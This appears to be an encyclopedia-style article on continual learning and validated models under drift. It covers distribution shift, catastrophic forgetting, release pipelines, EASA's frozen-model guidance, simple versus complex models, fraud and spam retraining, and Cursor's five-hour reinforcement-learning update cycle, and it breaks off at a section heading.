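# Continual learning and validated models in changing operating conditions

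## What a validated model is and how a deployed model can change

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a model can keep learning from new experience without losing what it learned earlier. Developers usually test a model before release, and people then use it for months or years while patients, customers, instruments and rules change. Without updates, the model's training may slowly stop fitting these conditions, but an updated model is no longer the one the developers tested.

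*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a research group builds a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is accurate and passes its tests at the hospital where the group built it, but its predictions are inaccurate at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data differ between the two sites and try a standard correction, importance weighting, which counts training cases more heavily the more they resemble the new hospital's patients. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that produces different numbers for the same patient. The right remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

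A deployed model's output can change substantially within weeks when its patients change. In 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% between the third week before and the third week after a health system's first COVID-19 case. They did not measure accuracy, and the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, so the increase does not prove that the model had become less accurate.

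### What validation covers

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that something meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application", wording taken from the quality standard ISO 9000. Its definition of reliability, from another standard, adds a time interval and the phrase "under given conditions". A validation result is therefore a statement that a particular version of a model met specified requirements for a specified use in a specified range of conditions. A validated model is a version that has such a result. A fixed model, which regulators often call "locked", is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change between deliberate releases.

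In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a single study at a new site is "only a snapshot". Even good results from tens of sites would not guarantee good performance at the next. On this argument, a validation result is evidence about the setting and period that the study covered, and should not be read as a permanent property of the model.

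The requirements matter as much as the conditions, since a model can keep meeting one requirement while failing another. A model has good discrimination if patients who develop the disease tend to get higher scores than patients who do not. It has good calibration if its estimated risks match the observed frequencies, so that about ten of every hundred patients with a score of 10% fall ill. If a clinic offers a biopsy whenever the estimated risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%, and its model ranks every patient correctly but doubles every risk, the clinic will offer many men biopsies they do not need. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration typically more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of place and time.

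### Distribution shift and drift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it meets in use. Write $X$ for the inputs (age, pulse, laboratory values) and $Y$ for the outcome (sepsis or not). The joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

Three kinds of shift follow from asking which factor changes. The examples come from Butler and colleagues.

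- Shift in the inputs, or covariate shift: $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ does not, as when a model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
- Shift in the frequency of outcomes, or label shift: $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ does not, as when a disease is rarer at another hospital but presents with the same symptoms.
- Shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or concept shift: $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, as when a new treatment protocol alters what happens to patients with the same features.

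Each kind of shift needs a different fix. Under a pure covariate shift, a model that had learned $P(Y\mid X)$ exactly would stay correct. Real models go wrong because their training data included too few older patients for them to learn the relation well at that age, and more data from such patients would help.

An engineer who knows the new disease rate can correct a model's scores for label shift without retraining the model. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given the findings equal the prior odds times a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the findings are among patients with the disease than among patients without it. Suppose the findings have a likelihood ratio of 9. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the risk is 50%. At a second hospital, where 2% have it, the same findings mean a risk of about 15.5%, but a model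 from the first hospital will still output 50% until its scores are corrected.

Under concept shift, the old records describe a relation between inputs and outcomes that no longer holds, and reweighting them cannot reveal the new one. Someone has to collect new outcomes or know from other sources what changed.

Most shifts in healthcare combine more than one type, Butler and colleagues write, and several different causes can produce the same statistical pattern. The monitoring equipment in the sepsis example changes how a given state of health appears in the data, $P(X\mid Y)$, which changes both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. The definition of the outcome can also change. When medicine moved from the "Sepsis-2" to the "Sepsis-3" criteria, sepsis was defined by signs of organ dysfunction instead of signs of inflammation, so a different set of patients counted as having it.

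Drift is distribution shift that develops over time. It can be as slow as the ageing of a population or as abrupt as an epidemic. The US Food and Drug Administration's glossary, quoted in Akin Gump's *FDA Publishes Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* (2024), uses the narrower term "data drift" for change in the distribution of inputs that a deployed model receives. A monitor that tracks only inputs can detect data drift but miss a pure concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same.

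### How a deployed system can change

Engineers can adapt a system to changing conditions in several ways. Generally, the methods they use more often change less of the model.

Periodic retraining is the slowest way to change a deployed model, and it can change the model most extensively. Developers gather newer data and train a new version at intervals or in response to a trigger. These intervals can be short. The ride-hailing company Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly, according to *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*. Unlike other kinds of change, each round of retraining produces a separate version that engineers can test before anyone depends on it, then keep or discard. ISO, the international standards body, makes the same distinction in the scope of its technical specification 24971-2 on medical devices with machine learning, which separates retraining after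 a period of use from continuous learning from patient data.

Online learning from labels drops the separate version. Each time the true outcome of a case becomes known, the system nudges its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that would have reduced its error $\ell$ on that case:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_t),\,y_t\big),$$

where $f_{\theta_t}$ is the current model and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The method can track a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but only as fast as trustworthy labels arrive. A sepsis score may have to wait for a diagnosis that doctors settle days later.

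Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using the inputs it receives for prediction. These inputs have no labels, so the method needs a substitute signal. Tent, an early method that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) takes as its basic example, lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more even. A two-way prediction of 60% against 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% against 10% has 0.33. Lowering entropy therefore pushes the model towards more confident predictions, whether or not they are correct.

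A related approach, test-time training, prepares the network for adaptation during its original training. Developers add a second task that needs no labels and shares the network's inner layers with the main task. In use, the system trains on the second task with each new input, which adjusts the shared layers. The benefit depends on how well the two tasks align. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) distinguishes methods that reset the model after each adaptation from those that keep the changes for later inputs. A reset removes any mistaken adjustments, which can otherwise accumulate.

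The remaining two ways do not change the parameters. In the first, a system writes notes to an external store and consults them later, which is how chatbots keep facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Retrieval is similar in that the system looks up documents and adds them to the text the model reads, so changing the documents can change the answers. In the second, a language model responds to everything earlier in the same session. A correction in the first message affects the tenth, but its effect ends with the session unless the system stores the correction.

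Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), sort these mechanisms into three levels by where the change resides:

- In-context: information builds up over the turns of one session and does not outlast it.
- Storage-based: the system writes to an external store that persists across sessions, while the weights (a neural network's parameters) stay the same.
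- Parameter-based: experience after deployment modifies the system's own parameters, and the modification persists.

They describe all three with the same notation. The system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$ after turn $t$ of session $s$, and it draws its output from $p(\cdot\mid z_{s,t},x)$, where $x$ is the input. In a frozen system the state stays at its starting value, so the same question produces the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. In a learning system the state depends on what came before, so two copies of the same release can come to behave differently. The group therefore wants evaluators to study how a system's behaviour changes over time, as well as how it behaves at a single checkpoint.

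Their three levels exclude new releases and one-off fine-tuning by users, because someone decides on each of those, so periodic retraining falls outside the levels too. A model with fixed parameters is also not necessarily a "frozen system" in their sense. A chatbot with memory, for example, may answer differently in March than in January even though its parameters haven't changed since release. They report that the first two levels are already in wide use, while changing a general-purpose model's weights after deployment remains a research topic. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, also describes the weights of leading language models as frozen once the models are in use. However, engineers have long updated some smaller predictive models online.

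### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Changing a network's parameters, unlike adding a note to a database, can cause catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities when the network trains on new data. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) explains the mechanism. A developer with data for all $T$ tasks would minimise the average loss $\frac{1}{T}\sum_k \mathcal{L}_k(\theta)$. In continual learning the data for earlier tasks are gone, so training minimises only the newest $\mathcal{L}_k$, which changes weights that the earlier tasks also use.

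A model with a single weight $w$ can show the effect. Let the loss on task A be $(w-1)^2$ and the loss on task B be $(w+1)^2$. Training on A sets $w=1$, with no loss. Training on B then moves $w$ to $-1$, which raises the loss on A to 4. Minimizing the sum of the two losses would instead give $w=0$, with a loss of 1 on each task. Large networks have many more weights, and often some settings of those weights work well for both tasks, but the data for B contain no information about which settings work for A. Researchers commonly measure forgetting on a task as the drop from the model's best accuracy on it to its accuracy at the end of training.

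The usual remedies restore some of that information. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) lists replay, regularisation and distillation. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, regularisation typically penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and distillation trains the new network to reproduce the old one's responses.

All of them restrain learning to some degree, which leads to the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which the same weights must be plastic enough to take in new things and stable enough to keep old ones. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes the opposite of forgetting, loss of plasticity, in which the changes from earlier learning leave a system less and less able to learn anything further. It also warns that stability "should not be confused with immutability". A fixed model keeps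 its old abilities because it cannot learn, but those abilities may be for conditions that have passed.

Forgetting affects a model's users through regressions, which are cases or abilities that the old version handled correctly and the updated one does not. Average scores can hide regressions. For example, if an update corrects 50 of a hospital's 1,000 test cases and breaks 30 others, accuracy rises by two percentage points, but patients like those in the 30 broken cases are now worse off.

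### The release pipeline

Developers who produce separate versions usually pass each one through a release pipeline, a sequence of checks between training and general use. Uber's account covers the common stages:

- Offline tests: engineers run the candidate on historical data and look for regressions.
- Shadow running: the candidate processes live inputs alongside the current version, and users never see its outputs.
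- Limited release: a small share of the traffic gets the candidate's outputs.
- Monitoring: automatic checks follow inputs, predictions and system health for as long as the model runs.
- Rollback: the operator, or an automatic rule, restores the last version known to work.

These stages assume that the candidate model does not change while people examine it. *Physical AI* (2026), on robots and other machines that act in the world, therefore has developers use operating experience to update the model offline, then validate it before a gated release. Any learning that changes parameters also gets version control and regression tests. Online adaptation has no pause for this examination unless its designers add one, because each adjustment takes effect on the next case. The test data can also become outdated. O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a chapter of a textbook on machine-learning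 systems, points out that a stationary test set is not enough for a model that developers retrain to follow a changing environment.

### Two risks to compare

Leaving a model fixed under drift can cause harm, and so can updating it. The updated model may have learned misleading patterns from its data, someone may have deliberately corrupted those data (data poisoning), or testing may have been too limited to reveal a regression. Whether to update a model depends on how the expected harm of updating it compares with that of leaving it unchanged.

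Let $h_t(f)$ be the expected harm from using model $f$ for one day under the conditions of day $t$. Keeping the original model $f_0$ for $T$ days leads to a total expected harm of $\sum_t h_t(f_0)$. If the model changes over time, and $f_t$ is the model in use on day $t$, the total is $\sum_t \mathbb{E}[h_t(f_t)]$. The expectation is needed because nobody knows each $f_t$ in advance. Updating lowers risk when the second sum is smaller.

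A single update shows what drives the result. With probability $1-p$ it is good and removes $g$ units of harm per day for the $D$ days until the next release. With probability $p$ it is bad and adds $b$ units per day for $d$ days, until someone notices and restores the old version. The update is worth making if

$$(1-p)\,g\,D > p\,b\,d.$$

Suppose one update in ten is bad, a good one removes 1 unit of harm a day for 30 days, and a bad one adds 20 units a day. The left side is then 27 and the right side is $2d$, so updating is safer if the operator can reverse a bad update within 13 days, and keeping the fixed model is safer if reversal takes a month. Faster drift raises $g$. More testing lowers $p$ but delays the release, which prolongs the harm from drift. An attacker can raise both $p$ and $b$. The comparison also assumes that harm can be added up and averaged, which suits unnecessary alerts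 better than deaths. It further assumes that $p$ is known, but nobody may have a good estimate of it for a system that adjusts itself thousands of times a day.

People hold three views, depending on how large they think these quantities are. Advocates of a fixed model hold that the evidence applies to one version, so that version should run unchanged until its developers have tested a replacement or withdrawn it. Advocates of learning in operation answer that the evidence describes past conditions, and that a model exposed to drift is safer if it can adapt. A middle group would let a model change only within limits approved in advance, as under a predetermined change control plan. Under this US arrangement for medical devices, a manufacturer states beforehand which changes it may make and how it will test each one.

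## The case for keeping a validated model fixed

People who want models to stay fixed usually accept that developers will replace them from time to time. They object to changing a model while people depend on it, before anyone has tested the result. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Test evidence applies to the object tested.
2. A model that keeps learning becomes a different object.
3. Where errors can kill or ruin people, nobody should rely on an untested object.
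4. Learning should therefore stop before release, and resume only in a copy that nobody depends on yet.

### How strong the premises are

Test evidence transfers less easily between versions of a neural network than between versions of ordinary software. An engineer can often trace a line of conventional code to the requirement it serves and show that a change in one module does not affect another. A trained network has no lines that can be traced this way, and many of its abilities share the same parameters, so developers have to infer how it will behave from samples of its behaviour. If the parameters change, samples taken before the change are weaker evidence of how the network will behave.

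The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how current practice with large language models depends on keeping the model fixed. Developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, so users are meant to get the model that evaluators examined. If the model keeps learning from its users, they get a series of changed models instead.

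One could object that "a different object" exaggerates the effect of a small update. Let $\varepsilon(f)$ be the share of cases that model $f$ gets wrong. The updated model $f_t$ can be wrong where the validated model $f_0$ was right only if the two give different answers, so on the same population of cases

$$\varepsilon(f_t) \le \varepsilon(f_0) + P\big(f_t(X)\neq f_0(X)\big).$$

If an updated model disagrees with the validated one on one case in a thousand, its error rate can be at most 0.1 percentage points higher, so some of the old evidence still applies. But this requires measuring the disagreement under current conditions, which is itself a test. The bound also treats all errors as equally serious, although the one case in a thousand could be a dangerous one, such as a landing in fog.

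One objection to keeping a validated model fixed is that testers could examine the learning procedure instead of each model it produces. If the procedure had produced safe models from a thousand varied data streams, that would be evidence that it would produce a safe model from the next one. But this evidence depends on the test streams resembling the real ones, and developers often want online learning because they cannot predict the real ones.

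Defenders of fixed models can accept that some updates would reduce harm and still place the burden of proof on those who want to change the model, because the people who rely on it are exposed to its errors and are entitled to evidence before it changes. This argument is most persuasive when nobody can estimate the probability of a bad update. However, the same standard applies to keeping an old model in new conditions, because nobody has tested it in those conditions either.

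### What a fixed version makes easier

Faults in a fixed model are easier to reproduce. If a sepsis model misses a patient on Tuesday, engineers can load the same version on Friday, give it the same record and watch it fail again, provided they also control any randomness. If the model has kept learning, they can do this only if the system stored Tuesday's parameters.

Keeping a model fixed also makes it easier to work out who is responsible for harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that when a learning system causes harm, the cause may lie in the original training, in what the system learned later or in the interaction between them. Such a system has no natural point at which it becomes a new version, so its documentation goes out of date and an auditor needs continuing access to its data and weights. With a fixed model, an investigator can at least name the version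 and the people who approved it.

Users can also learn a fixed model's limits. Nurses who work with one model for a year may find that it overestimates the risk for patients just back from surgery, and allow for that. If the model changes every night, what they have learned may be wrong the next day, even if the change improved the model.

Fixing the parameters is not enough to secure these benefits, because a changing memory or document store also alters a system's answers. The operator has to record the whole configuration, including documents, thresholds and surrounding software. Keeping a model fixed also creates a security risk, since attackers can repeatedly probe a model that doesn't change.

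### Aviation approves frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has built its guidance around fixed models. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, applies only to models that learn offline and are "frozen" by the time the agency approves them. The paper is not binding, but it shows manufacturers what the agency is likely to expect when they seek approval.

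Approval depends on learning assurance, EASA's term for systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process. Applicants must also show that the trained model performs well enough on unseen data and stays robust under foreseeable conditions. EASA wants systems to record data for monitoring and accident investigation. Investigators can replay the recorded inputs through the approved version of a frozen model, but if the model kept learning, they would also need a record of its changing parameters.

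Freezing a model is not enough to make it acceptable. For supervised learning, EASA will at first refuse airborne applications whose machine-learning components need assurance level A or B, the two highest, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D, where a failure would have minor effects. EASA cites limited operating experience as one reason, and says it does not yet have methods for showing that a model meets some of the most demanding objectives.

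The detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that EASA proposed in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07) appear to keep the same boundary. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation site, the draft excludes online learning systems and systems that could fail catastrophically. A joint working group of two standards bodies, Europe's EUROCAE and the US-based SAE, is preparing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation. In 2024, EASA described that standard as still in progress and planned to draw on it when completing its own accepted methods of compliance.

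In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment. The additions include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation" (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions, but developers can do this in a simulator and freeze the model afterwards. Its inclusion therefore does not show that EASA now accepts learning in flight.

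Because this guidance leaves online learning out of scope, it gives applicants no agreed method for showing that such a system is safe. For a manufacturer choosing a design today, this has much the same practical effect as a finding that online learning is unsafe, though the guidance contains no such finding.

### Can a simple model do without updates?

Keeping a model fixed is easier to justify if the model stays accurate as conditions change. Lukas (2026) argues in *Epistemic Compression* that simple models hold their accuracy better than complex ones in medicine, finance and other fields where relationships keep changing. A flexible model fits patterns that held only in its training period. A simpler model cannot represent many of those patterns, so its accuracy falls less when they disappear.

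Lukas calls a model "simple" if a few independent numbers describe its core behaviour, however many parameters it has. For example, the equations in a model of how a drug moves through the body reduce the patient's state to about four quantities, so the model cannot learn a misleading pattern from when nurses happened to draw blood.

Lukas defines the half-life of data, $\tau_{1/2}$, as the time a model takes to lose half its initial advantage over a naive baseline. If $\dot N$ useful cases arrive each year, only about $\tau_{1/2}\dot N$ are available before the old ones become outdated. A complex model may need more than that, and waiting does not help because old cases become outdated as new ones arrive. On this view, continual learning "merely delays collapse". Retraining also needs new labels, which are expensive and often arrive only after failures. Predictions that flip between versions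 undermine clinicians' trust, and fraudsters can exploit the retraining cycle.

The figures for intensive care fit this argument poorly. Lukas estimates that the data have a half-life of about three years and that 7,000 usable stays accrue each year, which gives about 21,000 cases per half-life against a stated requirement of at least 1,200. According to the paper, the real requirement is far higher when conditions shift, and data collection has to start again with each change of guideline, but the paper gives no figure for that higher requirement. The half-life also applies to a fixed model, because the model rests on data that lose half their value in about three years.

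Lukas tested the claim on 68,546 intensive care stays by training two models on the earliest years to predict death in hospital and never refitting them. One was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and it used nine inputs chosen by experts. The other was a neural network that used all available numeric inputs. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, which is 0.5 by chance.

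| Period | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

Lukas interprets this as favouring the simple model because its score hardly changed. But the neural network ranked patients better in both later periods, which would matter more to a hospital choosing between the two than how far each score had fallen. The methods section describes no separate test patients from 2008–2014, so the network's drop from 0.954 may largely reflect overfitting (memorising the training cases) rather than changes in medicine.

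The loan data support the thesis better. Lukas trained models on loans from 2011–2012 and tested them on loans up to 2016. The most complex model, a transformer, had its score fall from 0.720 to 0.681. The score of a logistic regression with eight inputs rose by 0.020, and the reported figures imply that it ended at 0.694 or higher, slightly above the transformer's.

Lukas also compared published results from 15 fields, using an index of how unstable and data-poor each field is. The index matched the type of model that won in 13 of them. In the unstable fields, however, a simple model could count as the winner if it degraded less, even if its rival still scored higher. Lukas counted intensive care on this basis. Lukas calls the comparison exploratory. None of this work tests the choice between a fixed model and an updated one, because both models in the loan and intensive-care experiments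 stayed fixed.

### Which shifts a simple model survives

A simple model keeps its accuracy when patterns it never used change. Suppose a physiological sign predicts an outcome in 75% of cases, while a label printed on the X-ray matches the outcome in 90% of the training cases. A model that relies on the label will look better in testing. At a hospital where the label is uninformative, its accuracy falls to 50%, while a model that uses only the sign stays at 75%. Lukas cites COVID-19 models that learned from hospital tags and the word "portable" on radiographs.

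A simple model is still vulnerable to a concept shift that changes what a sign predicts. If a new treatment lets patients survive with a sign that used to predict death, the simple model will be wrong for the same reason as any other model that uses that sign.

A change in the kinds of patients can favour either linear or more flexible models. A linear model that learned from normal and feverish patients that risk rises with temperature will give someone with hypothermia a dangerously low score. A more flexible model could learn that both extremes are dangerous, but only if its training data include both. In one of the two fields that went against the index, Lukas trained income models on men and tested them on women. The neural network's score rose by 0.025, while the logistic regression's fell by 0.017.

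When only the frequency of the outcome changes, AUROC stays the same for every fixed model, simple or complex. This is because AUROC compares the scores of people who have the outcome with the scores of people who do not, and the distribution of scores in each group has not changed. The estimated risks can still be badly wrong, as with the model whose estimate stayed at 50% where the true risk was 15.5%. A steady AUROC therefore cannot show that a model is safe to leave unchanged if people act on its risk estimates.

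Simple models are also easier to update. Lukas notes that they need little data to recalibrate, and recommends complex models only where they do significantly better on shifted data. This is a good reason to prefer simple models in unstable fields, but little reason never to update them.

### When the surroundings change

The main objection to a fixed model is that drift can raise its expected harm $h_t(f_0)$ even when the model has not changed. Defenders of fixed models answer that the operator should limit where the model is used instead of letting it adapt.

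Engineers begin by declaring the permitted conditions. EASA asks for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the machine-learning component. These set ranges for conditions such as weather and geography, and the range for one condition may depend on another. For instance, a camera system that guides landings might need better visibility at night than by day. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on Proposed Issue 03, explains that EASA treats these domains as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can check whether an output arose within the declared limits, even though nobody can trace it to a written rule.

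The system then has to detect inputs outside those limits and abstain, which usually means handing the case to a person. Let $a$ be the share of cases handed over, $h_{\text{in}}$ the model's expected harm per case within its limits, and $c$ the harm per case when a person decides. With perfect detection, the expected harm per case is

$$H = (1-a)\,h_{\text{in}} + a\,c.$$

Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, the model causes 1 unit of harm inside its limits and 20 outside them, while staff cause 4. If 5% of cases fall outside the limits, using the model for everything causes 1.95 units, and handing those cases to staff reduces this to 1.15. If drift pushes 60% of cases outside, the total is 12.4 units with the model alone and 2.8 with handover. Handover still prevents most of the harm, but staff must handle 600 of every 1,000 cases instead of 50. If there are too few staff, their error rate will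 probably rise.

The method fails under a concept shift that leaves the inputs looking normal. If harm inside the limits rises from 1 unit to 6 and 5% of cases still go to people, the total is 5.9, which is worse than using no model. The operator needs outcome data to notice the problem, and a learning system needs the same data to correct it.

Lukas suggests a different safeguard, a simple "gatekeeper" model that runs beside a complex one and halts the system when their outputs differ widely. The gatekeeper could catch a complex model that relies on a misleading pattern. It would miss errors that both models share, and it would sometimes halt the system when the simple model was wrong.

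Handing over to a person also takes preparation. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks for training, alerts and a workable means of override and recovery. The most automated systems may have no person present to take over. For these systems, mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 describes remote staff who respond to alerts, or an independent system that oversees them. That system would also need validation.

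If limits and hand-over are not enough, the operator can withdraw the model. Memorandum M-25-21 from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to have a plan to stop using a high-impact AI system that performs inadequately until they have brought it into compliance. If an agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the system. An agency therefore cannot keep a failing system running just because it once passed its tests, though the requirement does not in itself forbid learning in operation.

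Withdrawing a model is safe only if something acceptable can replace it. A hospital can return to a manual sepsis score, though this takes extra staff time. A bank that screens thousands of payments a minute for fraud cannot have people check them all, so switching off an outdated model may do more harm than leaving it on.

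## The case for learning in operation

A bank that cannot switch off its fraud model can either keep running an outdated version or update it quickly. Advocates of learning in operation think that many deployed models face the same choice. They argue that no test set or simulator fully reproduces the conditions of use, so some faults appear only once people depend on the model. They consider records of real use the best data for correcting those faults, and they argue that each day of delay causes avoidable harm.

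### How far tests differ from use

Some of the most concrete evidence comes from programming. Cursor makes an AI code editor and the model Composer, a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs commands at a user's request. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives four reasons why public coding benchmarks track real usefulness only loosely. Many focus on isolated bug fixes. Their instructions are more explicit than the requests developers actually type. Some of their answers have leaked into training data. Most score only whether the code works, while developers also care about readability, speed and cost.

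Cursor built a test set, CursorBench, from its engineers' sessions with coding agents. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and its description is much shorter. The choice of test can reverse a ranking. In Cursor's runs, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual (73.8% to 68.3%) but lower on CursorBench (48.4% to 56.5%). Cursor designed CursorBench and sells a competing model, but it had no obvious reason to favour one of these rivals over the other.

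This evidence supports learning in operation less directly than it may seem. CursorBench is a test set whose tasks Cursor regularly replaces as users' work changes. A developer who prefers fixed models could likewise use records of real use to write better tests and train the next version without hurry.

Users are hard to reproduce in tests. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer running commands is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Developers can train a second model to play the user, but its errors then become part of the training. The Cursor team also notes that programming is easier to simulate than robotics. Robot developers may therefore have more to learn from real use, although a bad update to a robot can injure someone.

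### What delay costs

*When to Retrain* (2026) opens with a fraud model whose error rate rises by 5% over an afternoon. The team can retrain at once, wait for stronger evidence or keep to next week's scheduled refresh. Even if the team starts retraining at once, the old model keeps scoring payments until the new one is ready.

A simple calculation shows when faster updates help. Suppose an operator replaces a model every $I$ days, and the newest data behind each version are already $L$ days old at its release, because labels, training and testing all take time. Over a full cycle, the average age of the newest data is

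$$L + \frac{I}{2}.$$

If the harm from drift grows in proportion to the age of the model's newest training data, the operator can reduce that harm by updating more often or by shortening the delay before new data can be used. When labels take 14 days to settle, changing from weekly to daily updates lowers the average age only from 17.5 days to 14.5. When labels arrive and training finishes within two hours, the same change lowers it from 3.6 days to 0.6.

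Long delays in feedback are common in security. Sophos, a security company, reports that labels for its data settle over days to months as more information comes in. *SR-Fraud* (2026), an experiment on payment fraud with weekly updates, allowed for such delays by withholding each week's outcomes until two more weekly cycles had passed. Rapid updating helps most where feedback is quick and conditions change fast. How fast conditions change in practice has to be measured separately in each field.

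### Spam, fraud and malware

Fraudsters, unlike patients being scored for sepsis, change their behavior to avoid detection, so a fraud detector that works helps cause the drift that makes it outdated. Stripe's *How we built it*, about the payment company's fraud detector Radar, describes a shift from mainly stolen-card fraud to a mix that includes rapid "card testing", in which criminals try many card numbers to find those that work. People who work on such systems generally assume that detectors need frequent updates. Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template*, a 2026 guide for companies buying fraud software, has buyers ask vendors how often they retrain and deploy their models, though Stripe sells such software and has an interest in the question.

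Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score each request for signs of automation. Every five minutes, its servers regenerate a file listing the traits that the model uses as inputs and send it across the network, because "bad actors change their tactics quickly". Cloudflare (2025) published these details after an outage on 18 November 2025, when the same rapid process spread a faulty file and disrupted traffic for about three hours. Cloudflare does not describe retraining the model's weights every five minutes.

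Antivirus companies also update their databases many times a day. Antiy released 84 updates to its virus database in one week of February 2026, adding 18,978 detection rules (Antiy, 2026). An engineer can usually withdraw a faulty rule without touching the rest, but retraining a network can change how it classifies any file. Google Cloud therefore describes a conflict in security modelling between keeping up with current threats and avoiding the unpredictable effects of changing a model.

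Some spam filters automatically change a neural network's parameters. The sample settings for Rspamd, an open-source filter, start training once the filter has collected 1,000 messages and keep the resulting network for two days. According to Debian's manual page, a neural-network plugin for another filter, SpamAssassin, adjusts its network with each message it learns from, and after every 100 it replaces that network with one rebuilt from stored data. An administrator can switch off the rebuilding, leaving only online learning. By default, however, the plugin does not learn from the filter's own verdicts, which could be wrong. These filters come close to ungated learning, and their mistakes are often reversible because a user can usually retrieve a message from the spam folder.

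Fraud teams more often train whole new versions of their models. Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* reported that Stripe had begun to train and evaluate new models daily, and Stripe later cut Radar's training time by more than 85%, to under two hours. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce system that starts a new round of training on expert-labelled cases when a seven-day average of the model's performance trends downwards and falls 5% below its level after the last update. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a fraud system in production that adapts automatically to changes in behaviour.

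Other fraud teams move more cautiously. In *SR-Fraud*, an automatic procedure verifies proposed changes before the system uses them, and the design also allows for human review. *ChequeMark* (2026) reports that the retraining pipeline for its model, which screens after-hours business deposits for fraud, is not yet in place. The paper proposes that the financial institution approve each retraining, and warns that retraining too often could make the model worse.

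### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer is a much larger model than a spam filter, and Cursor updates it from the reactions of its users. Jackson and colleagues describe the cycle in steps:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, while software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that the model processes, and turns the users' responses into rewards.
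3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Engineers run the new checkpoint through evaluation suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and begins again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. To measure the effect on Composer 1.5, the company ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. It reported these changes:

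| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, so an outsider cannot tell how precise the estimates are or how often users were dissatisfied to begin with. An edit that stays in the codebase may still contain a mistake. The figures also do not show how much of the benefit came from learning from real users and how much came from releasing every few hours. A version trained on the same interactions and released once a month might have gained as much.

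Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

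### Why the data have to be fresh

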